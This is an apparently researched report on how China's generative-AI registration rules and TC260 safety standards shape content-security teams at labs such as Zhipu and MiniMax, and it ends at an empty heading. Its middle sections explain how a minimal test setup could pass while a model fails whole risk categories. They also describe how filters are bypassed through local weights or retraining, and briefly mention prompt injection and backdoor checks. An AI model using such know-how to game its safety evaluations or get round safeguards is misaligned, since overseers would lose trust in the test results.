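# How Chinese regulation shapes content-security and safety teams at frontier AI labs

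## The rules a generative AI service must meet in China

In mainland China, a company must put a chatbot through a government review before offering it to the public. The company first assesses the model, then gives the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, a report on the assessment, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions, and accounts that officials can use to ask their own questions. If the provincial office is satisfied, the CAC's national office reviews the case again and issues a number that the company must display. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, which build some of China's most capable models, all work under these rules.

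The review gives each provider a good deal of work that does not fit naturally in a research group. Staff must compile the keywords and questions, write instructions for the people who label training data, correct a model that fails the review, and deal with the officials who rejected it. After launch, the provider must stop and report unlawful output for as long as the service runs, and update its filing when the service changes. A company could spread this work across its engineers and lawyers, but there is enough of it that a dedicated team is more likely.

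Chinese documents describe the aim of this work as *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, used "security" in its own English title for its 2024 text on generative AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated the title as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), because it judged that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with sabotage. Either word can mislead, as CSET's translation of a related draft on training data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, shows. CSET notes there that the draft's definition of the term covers both people's physical safety and the censorship of content that criticises Communist Party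 rule.

China's rules for public chatbots are mostly about content security, which means keeping unlawful, politically unacceptable or otherwise prohibited material out of a model's training data and answers. Catastrophic-risk research is separate work on measuring and preventing very large harms, such as help with biological weapons, or systems that deceive people or escape human control. A Chinese company's *anquan* team may do either or both, and its name doesn't show which.

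### The Interim Measures

The main legal text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The CAC and six other central government bodies issued the measures in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Zou and Zhang, two scholars of law and communication, say the measures target the risks of public-facing services, particularly risks concerning "information content safety and security".

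Article 2 applies the Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 22 includes providers who work through a programmable interface (an API, which lets other companies' software call the model), so a lab that sells access only to developers can still be covered. Article 2 also contains the main exemption, which covers companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop and use the technology but do not offer it to the mainland public. A lab can therefore train a model, experiment on it and use it in-house without any review. The Measures have no provision on publishing a model's weights for others to download and run.

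Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official statement of national and personal virtues. It then lists forbidden content: incitement to overturn the socialist system, harm to the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". The article also covers discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and accuracy, which are common subjects in European and American rules. Phrases as broad as harm to the nation's image give engineers few specific criteria to test against, and the TC260 texts exist largely to supply them.

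Article 7 requires providers to use training data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal ground for using personal information, and take effective steps to improve the data's "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". Article 8 covers annotation, the manual labelling of data from which a model learns how to respond. Providers must write clear, workable rules for their annotators, train them, and spot-check their work.

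Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of online information content, in effect treating the model's answers as the company's own publications. Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training, and report to the authorities. It must also warn, limit or suspend users who use the service illegally, and keep records. Article 15 requires a complaints channel, and Article 19 lets officials on an inspection require the provider to explain where the training data came from, how annotators labelled it and how the algorithm works.

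Article 17 applies only to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The phrase comes from an earlier CAC regulation, which applies it to forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, livestreaming, mini-programs and any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or can move people to a particular action. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time fits this description awkwardly, but Wang and Yang (王 and 杨), in *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, advise clients of the law firm Guantao that officials interpret the phrase loosely and that almost any information service for the public may fall under it.

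Article 21 first applies the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators may warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order corrections. They may suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *Cybersecurity 2026* that the CAC may take down public services, especially large ones, that have not completed the required filing. Criminal law can also apply, and they report that prosecutors have charged the founder of the AI service Alien Chat over pornographic content that its AI generated.

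### Algorithm filing and generative AI registration

Two procedures stem from Article 17. They are easy to confuse, partly because both are called *bei'an* (备案) in Chinese and partly because the article mentions only algorithm filing.

Algorithm filing is the older of the two. According to Xie, Ren and Zhou (解, 任 and 周) (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, it began with rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022, and a regulation on "deep synthesis" (machine-made text, voices, images and virtual figures) extended it in January 2023. An undated guide from Guangzhou's municipal government (广州市政府), *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the steps. The provider has ten working days from the start of its service to apply through the CAC's national online system. It enters its own details first, and can describe the algorithm and the products that use it only after reviewers approve those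 details. It submits a signed commitment, an account of how it meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment report, and a public statement of the algorithm's principles, workings, uses and purpose. The guide mentions no official test of what the algorithm produces.

Generative AI registration is much more demanding. The provider collects a form from the provincial CAC office, carries out its own assessment, and returns the form with a safety assessment report, its user agreement and privacy policy, its annotation rules, its blocked keywords and its test questions. It also supplies details of its API and two kinds of test account, one with the company's moderation layer switched on and one without it, so officials can see what the model produces unfiltered. They would notice if a lab relied on a keyword filter alone, which is presumably why so much of the work goes into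 training.

The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If either falls short, the provider revises the documents or adjusts the model based on the office's comments and applies again. If both pass, the office sends the case to the national CAC, which repeats the document check and does its own technical review. The provider then receives a registration number or, if it fails at this level, has to start the procedure again.

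Apps that call a model which has already passed go through a simpler process, in which the local CAC office enters them on a list (登记, *dengji*). Under the Guangzhou guide, they don't need a safety assessment report but must still submit the keywords, test questions and accounts. English reports tend to translate *dengji*, too, as "registration".

The wording of Article 17 and the deep synthesis rules both favour the stricter view that a chatbot's generative algorithm needs both an algorithm filing and a generative AI registration. Even specialists are imprecise about this. Yin and colleagues, of the law firm Fangda, state that generative products face a "dual filing" requirement, but in their worked example, only a product's search and ranking algorithms go to the algorithm register, while its generative part goes through generative AI registration.

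### How officials have run the review

The best-known account of the testing is a July 2024 Financial Times story, which Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes at length. People involved in the process told the newspaper that the CAC had required ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot, 01.AI and others to undergo a review. Officials asked each model batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An anonymous employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said that a special CAC team "came to our office and sat in our conference room" for the audit. The company failed the first time. The reason "wasn't very clear", so staff asked peers at other firms what had worked, guessed, and adjusted the model. They passed on the second attempt, after months.

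This is one person's description of one company in the system's first year. It fits poorly with the procedure in the Guangzhou guide, where the provincial office tells an unsuccessful applicant what to change.

By 2026 officials, at least in Beijing, were presenting the review as a service to business. In February the city said that one-to-one guidance had cut the average time for a registration from four months to two, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). In July the deputy head of its internet office, Li Degang, described four "service stations" in different districts, according to Qianlong's (千龙网) *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！北京亮出"AI家底"* (2026). The stations explain the rules, help with safety tests and do a first check of application documents, all for free. Li also announced a trial in which the stations would list apps themselves and the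 city would spot-check their decisions. Each station's annual appraisal would count both the number of listings and the quality of the products, which gives stations some incentive to approve apps.

Some local governments pay companies that register their AI services. The Haizhu district of Guangzhou offers up to 1 million yuan for a company's first generative AI registration and up to 200,000 yuan for an algorithm filing, under June 2024 rules that laoyaoba reprinted. The money and the advice make the process cheaper and quicker, but companies must still pass the test. No official source gives the share of applicants that fail.

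### The legal weight of the TC260 texts

The Interim Measures do not specify what a safety assessment should contain. TC260 did so in a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024, and then in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which has been in force since 1 November 2025. The two texts set out numerical pass marks, question banks and staffing duties. CSET has translated the standard, issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

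Neither document is a law. The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies may in principle decline to follow. But the 2024 document directs providers to assess themselves against its Chapter 9 when they file and to submit the report, and the introduction to the 2025 standard states that it supports "filing and registration management, testing, and evaluation". The materials on the Guangzhou list, such as keywords, test questions and annotation rules, closely match what the 2024 document tells companies to build. A provider that ignored the standard would still have to satisfy officials who use it as their reference, so for a public chatbot, following it is close to mandatory in practice.

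The 2025 standard's influence beyond the review itself is less certain. In the introduction to its translation, CSET writes that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in the Chinese industry. Officials can check a question bank on the day a company submits it, but they would find it harder to check that engineers regularly inspect the model for hidden backdoors, as the standard also requires.

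Some of the labs helped draft these texts. Baidu, Alibaba's cloud company and MiniMax are listed as drafting organisations for both the 2024 document and the 2025 standard. Zhipu is listed for the 2024 document, DeepSeek for the 2025 standard, and Moonshot for neither. The lists also include universities, state research institutes, the national computer emergency response centre and an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, but they do not show who wrote which clause. Shen Juncheng was one of the individual drafters of the 2025 standard. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) quotes a MiniMax employee of the same name, very probably the same person, praising the policy environment.

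### How many services have passed

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national registration and another 955 apps had gone through the local listing, according to the CAC's (国家网信办) *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The first ten months of 2026 therefore added 497 registrations, compared with 446 in all of 2025. These figures include industry-specific models and models that run on phones as well as general chatbots, so the frontier labs account for only a small part of them.

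City figures can count either local listings or services that have completed the full review. TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026) gives a total for 3 August 2026 without naming the procedure, but National Business Daily's (每日经济新闻) *上海市新增11款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) identifies the 211 as local listings. For the full review, Shanghai's count was 205 on 9 September, according to Jiemian's (界面新闻) *上海市新增17款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), and Beijing's was 325 by 28 October, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

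### Rules added since 2025

Measures that took effect on 1 September 2025 also require providers to attach both a visible and a hidden label to AI-generated content. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists the CAC, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security among the bodies that issued the measures. Beijing's internet office now reminds companies of the labelling requirement in the same notices that tell them to display their registration numbers.

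According to Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所) in *人工智能月刊* (2026), AI companions have had their own interim measures since July 2026. These companions are chatbots that imitate a human personality and hold a continuing relationship with the user. Yin and colleagues write that such a service must undergo a security assessment once it reaches certain thresholds, for example one million registered users, and that app stores must verify compliance before listing it. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 lists one such service among 133 new registrations. A company like MiniMax, which sells companion apps as well as models, therefore faces these checks on top of the ordinary review.

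More rules are on the way. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes a compulsory "minor mode" with time limits and parental controls, and draft rules on digital avatars that the CAC released for comment in April 2026. An official of the China Internet Network Information Center told China Daily that the authorities had drawn up around 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025. China still has no general AI law, but the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on one.

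## What the safety standard makes a company build and staff

TC260's 2025 standard, the basis for the safety assessment in a registration, lists tasks for a company to do, from choosing training data to handling complaints, but contains very little about how the company should organise itself. Most of the tasks need people, and many recur for as long as the service runs.

The standard's main text sets only two thresholds. No more than 5% of the content in any data source may be bad, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The other numbers are in Appendix B, which TC260 labels as reference material. TC260's 2024 technical document had most of the same thresholds in its main text. Moving them to an appendix loosens the rules on paper, but Appendix B also contains the guide to how an assessor checks compliance.

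### The 31 risks

Both texts use the same 31 risks to assess training data and answers. An item qualifies if it shows none of these risks, and the qualified rate is the share of sampled items that qualify. The table gives the five groups of risks and the minimum test material for each.

| Group | Risks | Keywords | Test questions | Questions to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 1,600 (200 per risk) | 400 (50 per risk) | 160 (20 per risk) |
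| Discrimination | 9 | 900 (100 per risk) | 450 (50 per risk) | 180 (20 per risk) |
| Commercial violations | 5 | no quota | 100 (20 per risk) | no quota |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | no quota | 140 (20 per risk) | no quota |
| Failure to meet the needs of specialised services | 2 | no quota | 40 (20 per risk) | no quota |
| Total | 31 | 2,500 | 1,130 | 340 |

The values group repeats the forbidden content in Article 4 of the Interim Measures. The discrimination group includes bias by region, occupation and health as well as by ethnicity and gender. The commercial group covers matters such as copyright and trade secrets, and the rights group covers health, privacy, reputation and the use of a person's likeness. The last group applies to fields like medicine, counselling and finance, where an answer can fail by being badly wrong or no help. The first two groups contain just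 over half of the risks but three-quarters of the test questions reserved by quota.

### Collecting and filtering data

Before a company collects data from a source (such as a web domain, a supplier or an open dataset), it must sample the content. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning it contains any of the 29 risks in the first four groups, the company may not collect from that source. It must sample again after collection and discard the source if the share exceeds 5%. It must then filter all the data using keywords, manual checks and classifiers (models that sort content into categories).

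The assessment tests the data that remains after filtering. For each type of data, such as text or images, staff check at least 4,000 random items, and at least 96% must qualify. They also run software over at least 10% of the total, and at least 98% of that sample must qualify. Choosing sources carefully isn't enough, because a dataset built entirely from sources at the 5% ceiling would probably exceed the manual check's 4% limit on bad items without filtering.

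Meeting the training-data requirements is mainly work for data engineers, with reviewers to read samples of the data. It also takes people with legal training, because the company must keep licences for open datasets, contracts for purchased data, collection records for data it gathers itself, and users' permission if it trains on their conversations. The standard requires one specific post for this work, a person in charge of intellectual property in the training data, and assessors interview that person.

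A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), comes closer to prescribing a team. It recommends that a provider set up a security team for training data and a department to supervise it. Assessors would check the organisation chart and interview staff, but a company can pass without meeting this recommendation. Companies must regularly train and test people in key data posts. They must also have separate keyword lists and classifiers for each language in the data, which presumably means hiring people who know what is sensitive in each language.

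The companion standard requires every source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type. If a source means a single web domain, as it can in the main standard, a lab could use no more than 100 domains for all its text in a language. No lab could build a frontier model that way, so companies and assessors must be reading the requirement more loosely.

### Annotation

The standard separates functional annotation, which teaches the model to do a task, from safety annotation, which teaches it to respond safely. The company must train annotators in the law, the annotation rules, the tools and the methods of checking, then test them and let only those who pass do the work. It must also retest them periodically, and nobody may review their own annotations.

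Staff check a sample of every batch of functional annotation, and if they find any unlawful or unhealthy content, the company must throw out the whole batch. For safety annotation, a reviewer must approve every item. This is one of the most labour-intensive duties in the standard, because the number of reviewers must grow with the amount of safety data.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) divides annotation work among four roles. Executors produce the annotations, reviewers check them, arbitrators settle disagreements, and supervisors inspect the process. The number of people depends on the size of the task. The specification recommends at least 200 safety items for each risk, or 6,200 in all, and recommends that safety items make up at least 3% of all annotated items. Once a dataset passes about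 207,000 items, 3% comes to more than 6,200. If more than 5% of the safety items fail verification, the batch is void.

Its examples give an idea of what a safety annotator does, including some ordinary fact-checking. One model answer refuses to help a user download pirated software and cites China's copyright law. Another responds to a question about how to build a perpetual motion machine by explaining why physics rules one out.

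The State Administration for Market Regulation's April 2024 draft, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024), recommended that safety annotation make up 30% of the annotation for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adapts a model to particular tasks. The final figure is 3% of the whole annotated dataset, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the cut is still large. The final text also distinguishes the party that needs the data from the party that organises the annotators. If a lab hires a contractor, most of these annotators would not appear in its own headcount.

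### Training and test materials

During training, the company must treat the safety of the model's output as one of the main measures of quality. To improve safety, the standard suggests fine-tuning the model on data annotated for safety. It also suggests a bank of questions that provoke bad answers, which engineers can use first to correct the model and then to retest it. Writing these questions is close to what AI companies elsewhere call red-teaming.

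A model's score under the standard depends only on its raw output. In 2024, according to CNBC, an AI expert working on a Chinese chatbot told the Financial Times that developers struggle to prevent every harmful answer, so they add a layer that replaces bad answers in real time. Such a layer can protect the public service, but it can't raise the model's score.

For the assessment itself, the company needs:

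- a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated every week;
- at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, updated every month;
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, also updated every month;
- classifiers that can recognise all 31 risks.

An engineer can build the classifiers, but updating the lists takes editors who follow the news and official policy closely enough to know which names, events and phrases have become sensitive. The company needs these editors permanently, even between model releases.

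### A lab that builds the minimum

If a lab with a text-only chatbot builds only what Appendix B describes, the quotas determine the subject of 2,500 of its 10,000 keywords and 1,130 of its 2,000 test questions. The lab can choose the other 7,500 keywords and 870 questions itself, and nothing stops it from choosing easy ones.

Staff draw 1,000 test questions at random, put them to the model and judge the answers by hand. At most 100 answers may be unsafe. Staff also draw at least 1,000 questions and use software to check the answers, at least 90% of which must be safe. They then test the model on 300 of the questions it should refuse, of which it must refuse at least 285, and 300 of the questions it should answer, of which it may refuse at most 15.

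With the 4,000 items of training data, that makes 5,600 items to judge by hand. At a minute each, one person could judge them in about 93 hours. Writing the questions, annotating the data and retraining a model that fails will usually take far longer than this sampling.

Because of the limit of 15 refusals, the lab can't just train the model to decline every political question. Such a model would do well on the main safety test, since a polite refusal contains no subversion or separatism, but it would refuse too many of the questions it is supposed to answer. Those questions must include at least 20 on each of 13 topics, and nine of the topics concern China: its political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history, and heroes and martyrs. (The other four are gender, age, occupation and health.) At least 180 of the 500 questions are therefore about China, and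 a random sample of 300 would include about 108 of them. A model that refused them all would have about seven times as many refusals as the limit allows. The lab must teach the model answers that officials will accept, which takes staff who know the official position on each subject.

Officials reportedly apply a similar limit in their own tests. The Financial Times, as quoted by Language Log, reported that the CAC had capped the number of questions a model could decline. Chatbots in public use were still declining many questions in 2024, and Alibaba's replied that it had "not yet learned how to answer this question". A model can evidently pass the test and still avoid many subjects after release, especially if the company adds a filter.

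The minimum may also be far below what officials expect. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the CAC required 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. Those figures are at least 10 times the written minimums of 2,000 and 500, which were the same then as now. If the reported figures are right, writing the questions could occupy a team by itself.

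### What an average can hide

The 90% pass mark applies to the whole sample, with no separate mark for each risk. For example, at least 50 of the bank's 2,000 questions, or 2.5%, must cover incitement to subvert state power. A model that gave a forbidden answer to all of those 50 would produce about 25 unsafe answers in a sample of 1,000. Even if the sample included all 50, they would make up only half of the 100 unsafe answers allowed.

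A model could fail on more than one risk and still pass. If it also gave forbidden answers to every question on separatism and terrorism, the expected number of unsafe answers would be about 75, and it would pass if its other answers were safe. The seven risks to other people's rights, which include privacy and physical and mental health, have a combined minimum of 140 questions, or 7% of the bank. A model could fail all of those and still pass. A careful lab would score each risk separately. The standard requires procedures for identifying all 31 risks, but it doesn't require the lab to pass on each one.

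The refusal test catches some of these failures. It covers the 17 risks in the first two groups, with at least 20 questions on each. If a risk has only 20 questions, it makes up 4% of a 500-question bank. A model that answered all of them instead of refusing would make about 12 errors in a 300-question test and would usually pass, since the limit is 15. If the lab spread its 500 questions evenly over the 17 risks, each would have about 29, and the same model would make about 17 errors and probably fail. The result therefore depends on how the lab allocates the questions beyond the required minimums. The standard requires no refusal questions for the other 14 risks.

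Officials' own questions are a better safeguard, because the company doesn't write them and an official who notices a weakness can keep asking about it. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with socialist characteristics* describes several cycles of direct testing by the authorities. But press accounts of these tests, including Davies (2024), in *Communist AI?*, mostly mention political subjects and Xi Jinping. Officials would very likely notice if a model failed on subversion, but they seem less likely to notice failures on privacy or health.

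### Running the live service

Once the service is open, the company must screen what users type, again with keywords and classifiers, and publish a rule for suspending those who repeatedly enter prohibited content. Security engineers watch for attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone gives the model instructions that override its own. Support staff take complaints by phone, email or another channel and answer them within a time limit the company sets.

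The standard also requires "monitoring personnel", whose listed duties are to keep up with national policy and to collect and analyse complaints from third parties. A company could give this job to policy analysts who rarely see a live conversation. The term in the Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), is 监看人员 (*jiankan renyuan*), literally people who monitor and watch, though, which suggests moderators reading conversations as they happen.

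The number of monitoring personnel must suit the scale of the service, but the standard gives no ratio of staff to users or conversations. Assessors check the company's staffing document, judge whether the number is suitable, and look for records of improvements that came from monitoring. Nobody can work out the size of a lab's monitoring team from the rule, because two labs with equally popular chatbots could pass with teams of very different sizes.

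The company must assess the model again after each important update or upgrade. The standard does not define "important", but assessors expect a record for every such update. A lab that releases several models a year therefore has to make the assessment a regular part of its release schedule and have testers and engineers available each time.

### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The clause on monitoring personnel is nearly the same in both texts. The 2025 standard adds an interview in which assessors check whether the monitors understand their duties and can carry them out, so a company that had only put names on a list would have trouble passing.

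If a company did the assessment in-house, TC260's 2024 document required at least three responsible people to sign the report: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the whole assessment, and the person in charge of its legal part. The person in charge of the whole assessment had to be a main manager of the company or its head of cybersecurity, and the person in charge of the legal part had to be a main manager or the head of legal affairs. A legal representative who also held one of those posts could sign in both capacities. The 2025 standard has no signature clause, though provincial offices may still ask for signatures on their own forms.

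The 2024 document required companies to give annotators "adequate and reasonable time" for each task, but the 2025 text does not. Annotators' training and examination now explicitly include the law. The 2025 text recommends rather than requires written safety rules for all 31 risks. Companies can also decide when to suspend a user, whereas the 2024 document set the limit at three prohibited inputs in a row or five in a day. TC260 also dropped a duty to assess the supply chain for chips and software, and a general clause on the long-term risks of AI.

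Most of the additions are technical. Companies must now check their models regularly for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) and remove any they find. Assessors want to see both a method and records of its use. The standard does not prescribe a method, so the lab needs someone who knows enough about machine-learning security to choose one. That is a different skill from judging whether an answer is politically acceptable.

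Models that run on a phone or other device have their own rules. The user must activate the service through an official channel, and the device must carry a security module that checks output against a keyword library and keeps logs. When the device is online, the company must update the keywords and send out security policies. The company must promptly fix any security flaw it finds in the model, for example with a patch, and after a major update it must send repeated reminders to users who still have an old version. A lab that puts its models on devices therefore needs engineers to maintain the safety controls on copies of the model that it no longer runs itself.

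## How Chinese labs staff and direct the work

Zhipu and MiniMax both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in early 2026, and the exchange's rules require them to report on their staff, committees and risk controls. Zhipu's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) lists 937 permanent employees at the end of 2025, and MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 415 full-time employees on the same date. Neither total shows how many people work on content security, but each limits how large an in-house team could be.

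ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had moderators, keyword lists and review software years before they had to register a chatbot. A start-up has to build or buy all of this.

### Zhipu

Zhipu (Z.ai in English) divides responsibility between two committees. Its Science and Technology Ethics (Review) Committee reviews models before development and before launch. It also drafts the service agreement, sets up complaint channels and plans for security incidents. The Security, Compliance and Technology Assurance Committee oversees the protection of data and systems. Its rules cover five areas, including content security, but its three sub-committees deal with data security, information security and personal information.

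The two committees don't necessarily have a large staff. Their members are probably managers with other jobs, helped by a liaison from each business line. In 2025 the company held three training sessions on data security and customer privacy, with a total attendance of 32. It describes two sessions that year for all the liaisons, so there are presumably few of them.

Staff below the committees do most of the daily work. Engineers clean the training data several times and give more weight to text from "mainstream media", which in official Chinese usage usually means party and state outlets. Annotators must pass training and an assessment, and follow rules based on the core socialist values. Reviewers check all of their work at two levels. A "Blue Team" tests the company's defences by attacking them, much as a red team does elsewhere. Once a service is running, software screens all the content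 and people review selected cases.

The software draws on a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms, 50 times the minimum of 10,000 in the 2025 national standard. The database may cover fewer subjects than its size suggests. Chinese internet users often get around filters with homophones, abbreviations and deliberate misspellings, so one banned name can take up dozens of entries. Somebody still has to find and add each new variant, or build software that does.

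Zhipu breaks down its 937 employees by sex, age, rank, education and region, but none of these categories shows who works on content security. Only 47 employees have less than a bachelor's degree, so any large annotation team on the permanent staff would consist almost entirely of graduates. That would be an expensive way to label data, which is weak evidence that Zhipu has no such team. The total excludes contractors and anyone else who isn't a permanent employee.

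### MiniMax

MiniMax gives its product teams the first responsibility for spotting risks. Its legal team designs and coordinates the controls, and its internal auditors check whether they work. The company reviews each product for ethics, security and "cultural compliance" from the start of the project until the product is withdrawn. It screens content with software, then with human reviewers, and prioritizes user complaints in the review queue.

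None of MiniMax's top managers has content security in their title, so whoever runs it either works at least one level down or does it alongside another job. The chapter *Directors and Senior Management* in MiniMax's draft listing document names four top managers: a chief executive who is also chief technology officer, a chief operating officer, and the heads of language and visual models. The board has committees for audit, nominations, pay and corporate governance. The lack of a senior content-security title isn't surprising in a company of about 400 people, and it is weak evidence of how seriously MiniMax takes the work.

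MiniMax had 385 employees in September 2025, nearly 74% of them in research and development, according to Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025). That leaves about 100 people for all other work, including sales, finance, law and customer support, so the company probably employed fewer than 100 moderators directly. The total number of people working on content security could be higher, because some of the researchers may build safety classifiers or train models to refuse.

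These 100 people supported an average of 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, according to MiniMax's draft listing document. About 20 million of those users were on its companion app, called Talkie abroad and Xingye in China. If each user sent just one message a month, and a moderator could judge one every ten seconds for eight hours a day, reading them all would take about 440 moderators, more than the company's entire staff. Users send far more than that, so software must do nearly all the screening, and people can see only what it flags or what users report.

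Even that reduced load would be heavy for a team drawn from 100 people, and MiniMax apparently uses contractors for some of it. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, based on the two companies' prospectuses, reports in a single sentence that MiniMax outsources content moderation, data labelling and digital marketing, but doesn't name or count the contractors. If the report is right, most of the people who do MiniMax's content security may work for other companies, and the figure of 415 employees is a poor guide to the scale of the work.

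### The platform companies

ByteDance had a moderation staff years before it had its chatbot, Doubao. In April 2018, after regulators closed the company's joke-sharing app Neihan Duanzi, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming promised to expand the review staff from 6,000 to 10,000, which is about 24 times MiniMax's entire workforce. Alibaba and Tencent also ran services full of user-posted content, which the law already required them to police.

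On the first day, a company that already runs a social platform can give its chatbot team classifiers, lists of sensitive terms, trained moderators, and managers who know the officials. Start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot had no such platform to draw on. Even a company with a platform also needs people who can write test questions, annotate good answers and retrain the model, because its moderators judge finished posts and can delete them, while the registration tests score the model's raw answers.

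Sharing staff also makes teams hard to count. If the same moderators handle reports from both ByteDance's video app Douyin and its chatbot Doubao, the company could say exactly how many reviewers it has without revealing how much of their time goes to AI. A small team with "Doubao safety" in its name could also depend on hundreds of people elsewhere in the company.

### Buying the work in

Annotation and moderation are the easiest jobs to contract out, because the lab can write the rules, send the material and check a sample of the results. Vendors can also easily sell keyword lists and test questions, since every applicant needs them and they cover many of the same sensitive subjects. But the standard requires regular updates to both, so a lab that buys them needs something like a subscription.

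Law firms such as Guantao and Fangda publish advice on the filing. MiniMax also uses outside lawyers after launch, when they join its staff in regular reviews of product features, marketing and content. Beijing's free service stations presumably take some business from anyone who charges for the same help.

A lab can't outsource all of its content-security work. The Interim Measures make the provider responsible for what its model produces, even if a contractor wrote the keyword list. If a model fails the tests, someone with access to its weights has to retrain it, and few labs would give a contractor that access. So even a lab that outsources as much as it can needs a few engineers who understand the tests and someone to respond to officials.

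### Safeguards in the model and filters around it

Some of this work affects the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Zhipu changes them when it removes material from the training data, gives state media more emphasis or trains on people's ratings of answers. The database of 500,000 terms is part of the service around the model, so Zhipu can change it overnight without retraining.

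The difference matters most when a model leaves the company's servers. Zhipu and MiniMax both publish the weights of some models for anyone to download. MiniMax also licenses models for customers to run on their own systems, and ChinaTalk notes that Zhipu's public-sector clients prefer this arrangement for privacy. The weights include the trained behaviour but not the filters, so the model runs without filters unless the company supplies them separately or the customer builds new ones.

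DeepSeek's own service has a filter of this kind. It compares each user's query with a list of keywords and, if there is a match, passes the conversation to a second model, which decides whether to withdraw the answer. Running the downloaded weights at home avoids this filter but not the behavior DeepSeek trained into the model. Retraining can undo that behavior too. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China.

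In September 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of small models that classify prompts and answers as safe, unsafe or controversial. Anyone can download the models, but they only protect a chatbot if its operator installs them. The operator also chooses whether to treat controversial content as safe or unsafe. Their content categories include politically sensitive topics, violence, sexual content, self-harm and personal data. One version checks a complete text, while another checks an answer piece by piece as the main model writes it, so the service can stop the answer partway through.

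Officials also test models without their filters, so much of the work is done in the months before release, mostly by annotators and training engineers. A lab that relied more on filters would need fewer annotators and training engineers, and more people to keep the filters up to date after release.

### How enforcement sets priorities

Registration puts politics near the top of a lab's priorities, and enforcement campaigns can add other priorities at short notice. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (Xinhua, September 2026) reported that authorities across the country had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content, acted against over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. The targets were false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people, and content that infringes the rights of minors. "False information" can cover political speech,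 but the cases the CAC published involved faked faces and voices and sexually explicit AI characters.

The campaign behind the 5.61 million items covered social media, websites and many kinds of apps, and much of the material was probably content that people had made with AI and then posted. The figure therefore does not measure how often chatbots produce unacceptable output. The CAC said that Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training data and output and done more to comply with the labelling rules, but it gave no figures for these four services. Tighter review does not necessarily mean more staff, because a company can also tighten review by changing a setting.

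The CAC's list of platforms that improved their detection systems also includes the same four companies, through Douyin, Taobao, Tencent and Baidu. These platforms expanded their databases of manipulated faces, cloned voices and known violations. ByteDance could use a database built for Douyin to check Doubao's output, while a start-up would have to build or buy its own. A campaign like this therefore probably costs a start-up more per user than it costs a platform company.

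Local officials also influence which staff a company needs. Xinhua reported that Beijing officials told platforms to upgrade their review systems to catch new variants of banned material, which takes engineers and editors. Shanghai officials pressed platforms to audit themselves, a job for compliance staff. MLex (2025) reported that Shanghai's internet regulator had already told more than 110 companies, including Shanghai-based MiniMax, to follow the labelling rules and had promised more inspections.

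### Which jobs the regulation explains

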